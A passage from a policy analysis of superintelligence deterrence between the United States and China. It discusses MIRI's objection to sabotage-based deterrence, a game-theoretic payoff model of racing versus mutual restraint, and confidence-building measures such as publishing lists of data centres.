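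MIRI considers the argument circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets that have nothing to do with a superintelligence bid, but its rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to provide enough information at first, and states to add inspections later as they look for something safer than sabotage based on guesswork. Espionage may be good enough to start this process, but only if it can detect an early recursion, which is the task it is worst at.

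The limits would need less trust than a simple promise, because each side could check on the other and would still be able to sabotage its projects. But each side would have to trust the equipment and expect the bargain to outlast a change of government. America's withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear agreement give Beijing reason to doubt that the bargain would last.

In the final version of their game, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that cooperation and deterrence make mutual restraint worth 5 points to each state, while racing alone is worth 3, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. If p is again the probability that the rival races, racing yields 3 − 2p on average and restraint 5 − 5p. Racing is then the better choice only if p exceeds two thirds, compared with one third in the earlier stag hunt. As before, the numbers only rank the outcomes, but if restraint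 is attractive enough, inspectors don't have to prove that a rival is holding back, as long as they keep a government from becoming fairly sure that it is racing.

The United States could take some steps without waiting for an agreement. It could publish a list of its largest data centres, keep military work out of those that train frontier models, and require laboratories to report how much of their research is done by AI. Such confidence-building measures make a state's behaviour easier to predict without binding it. China could still suspect a secret project, but it would have less reason to treat every new fab or data centre as part of one.
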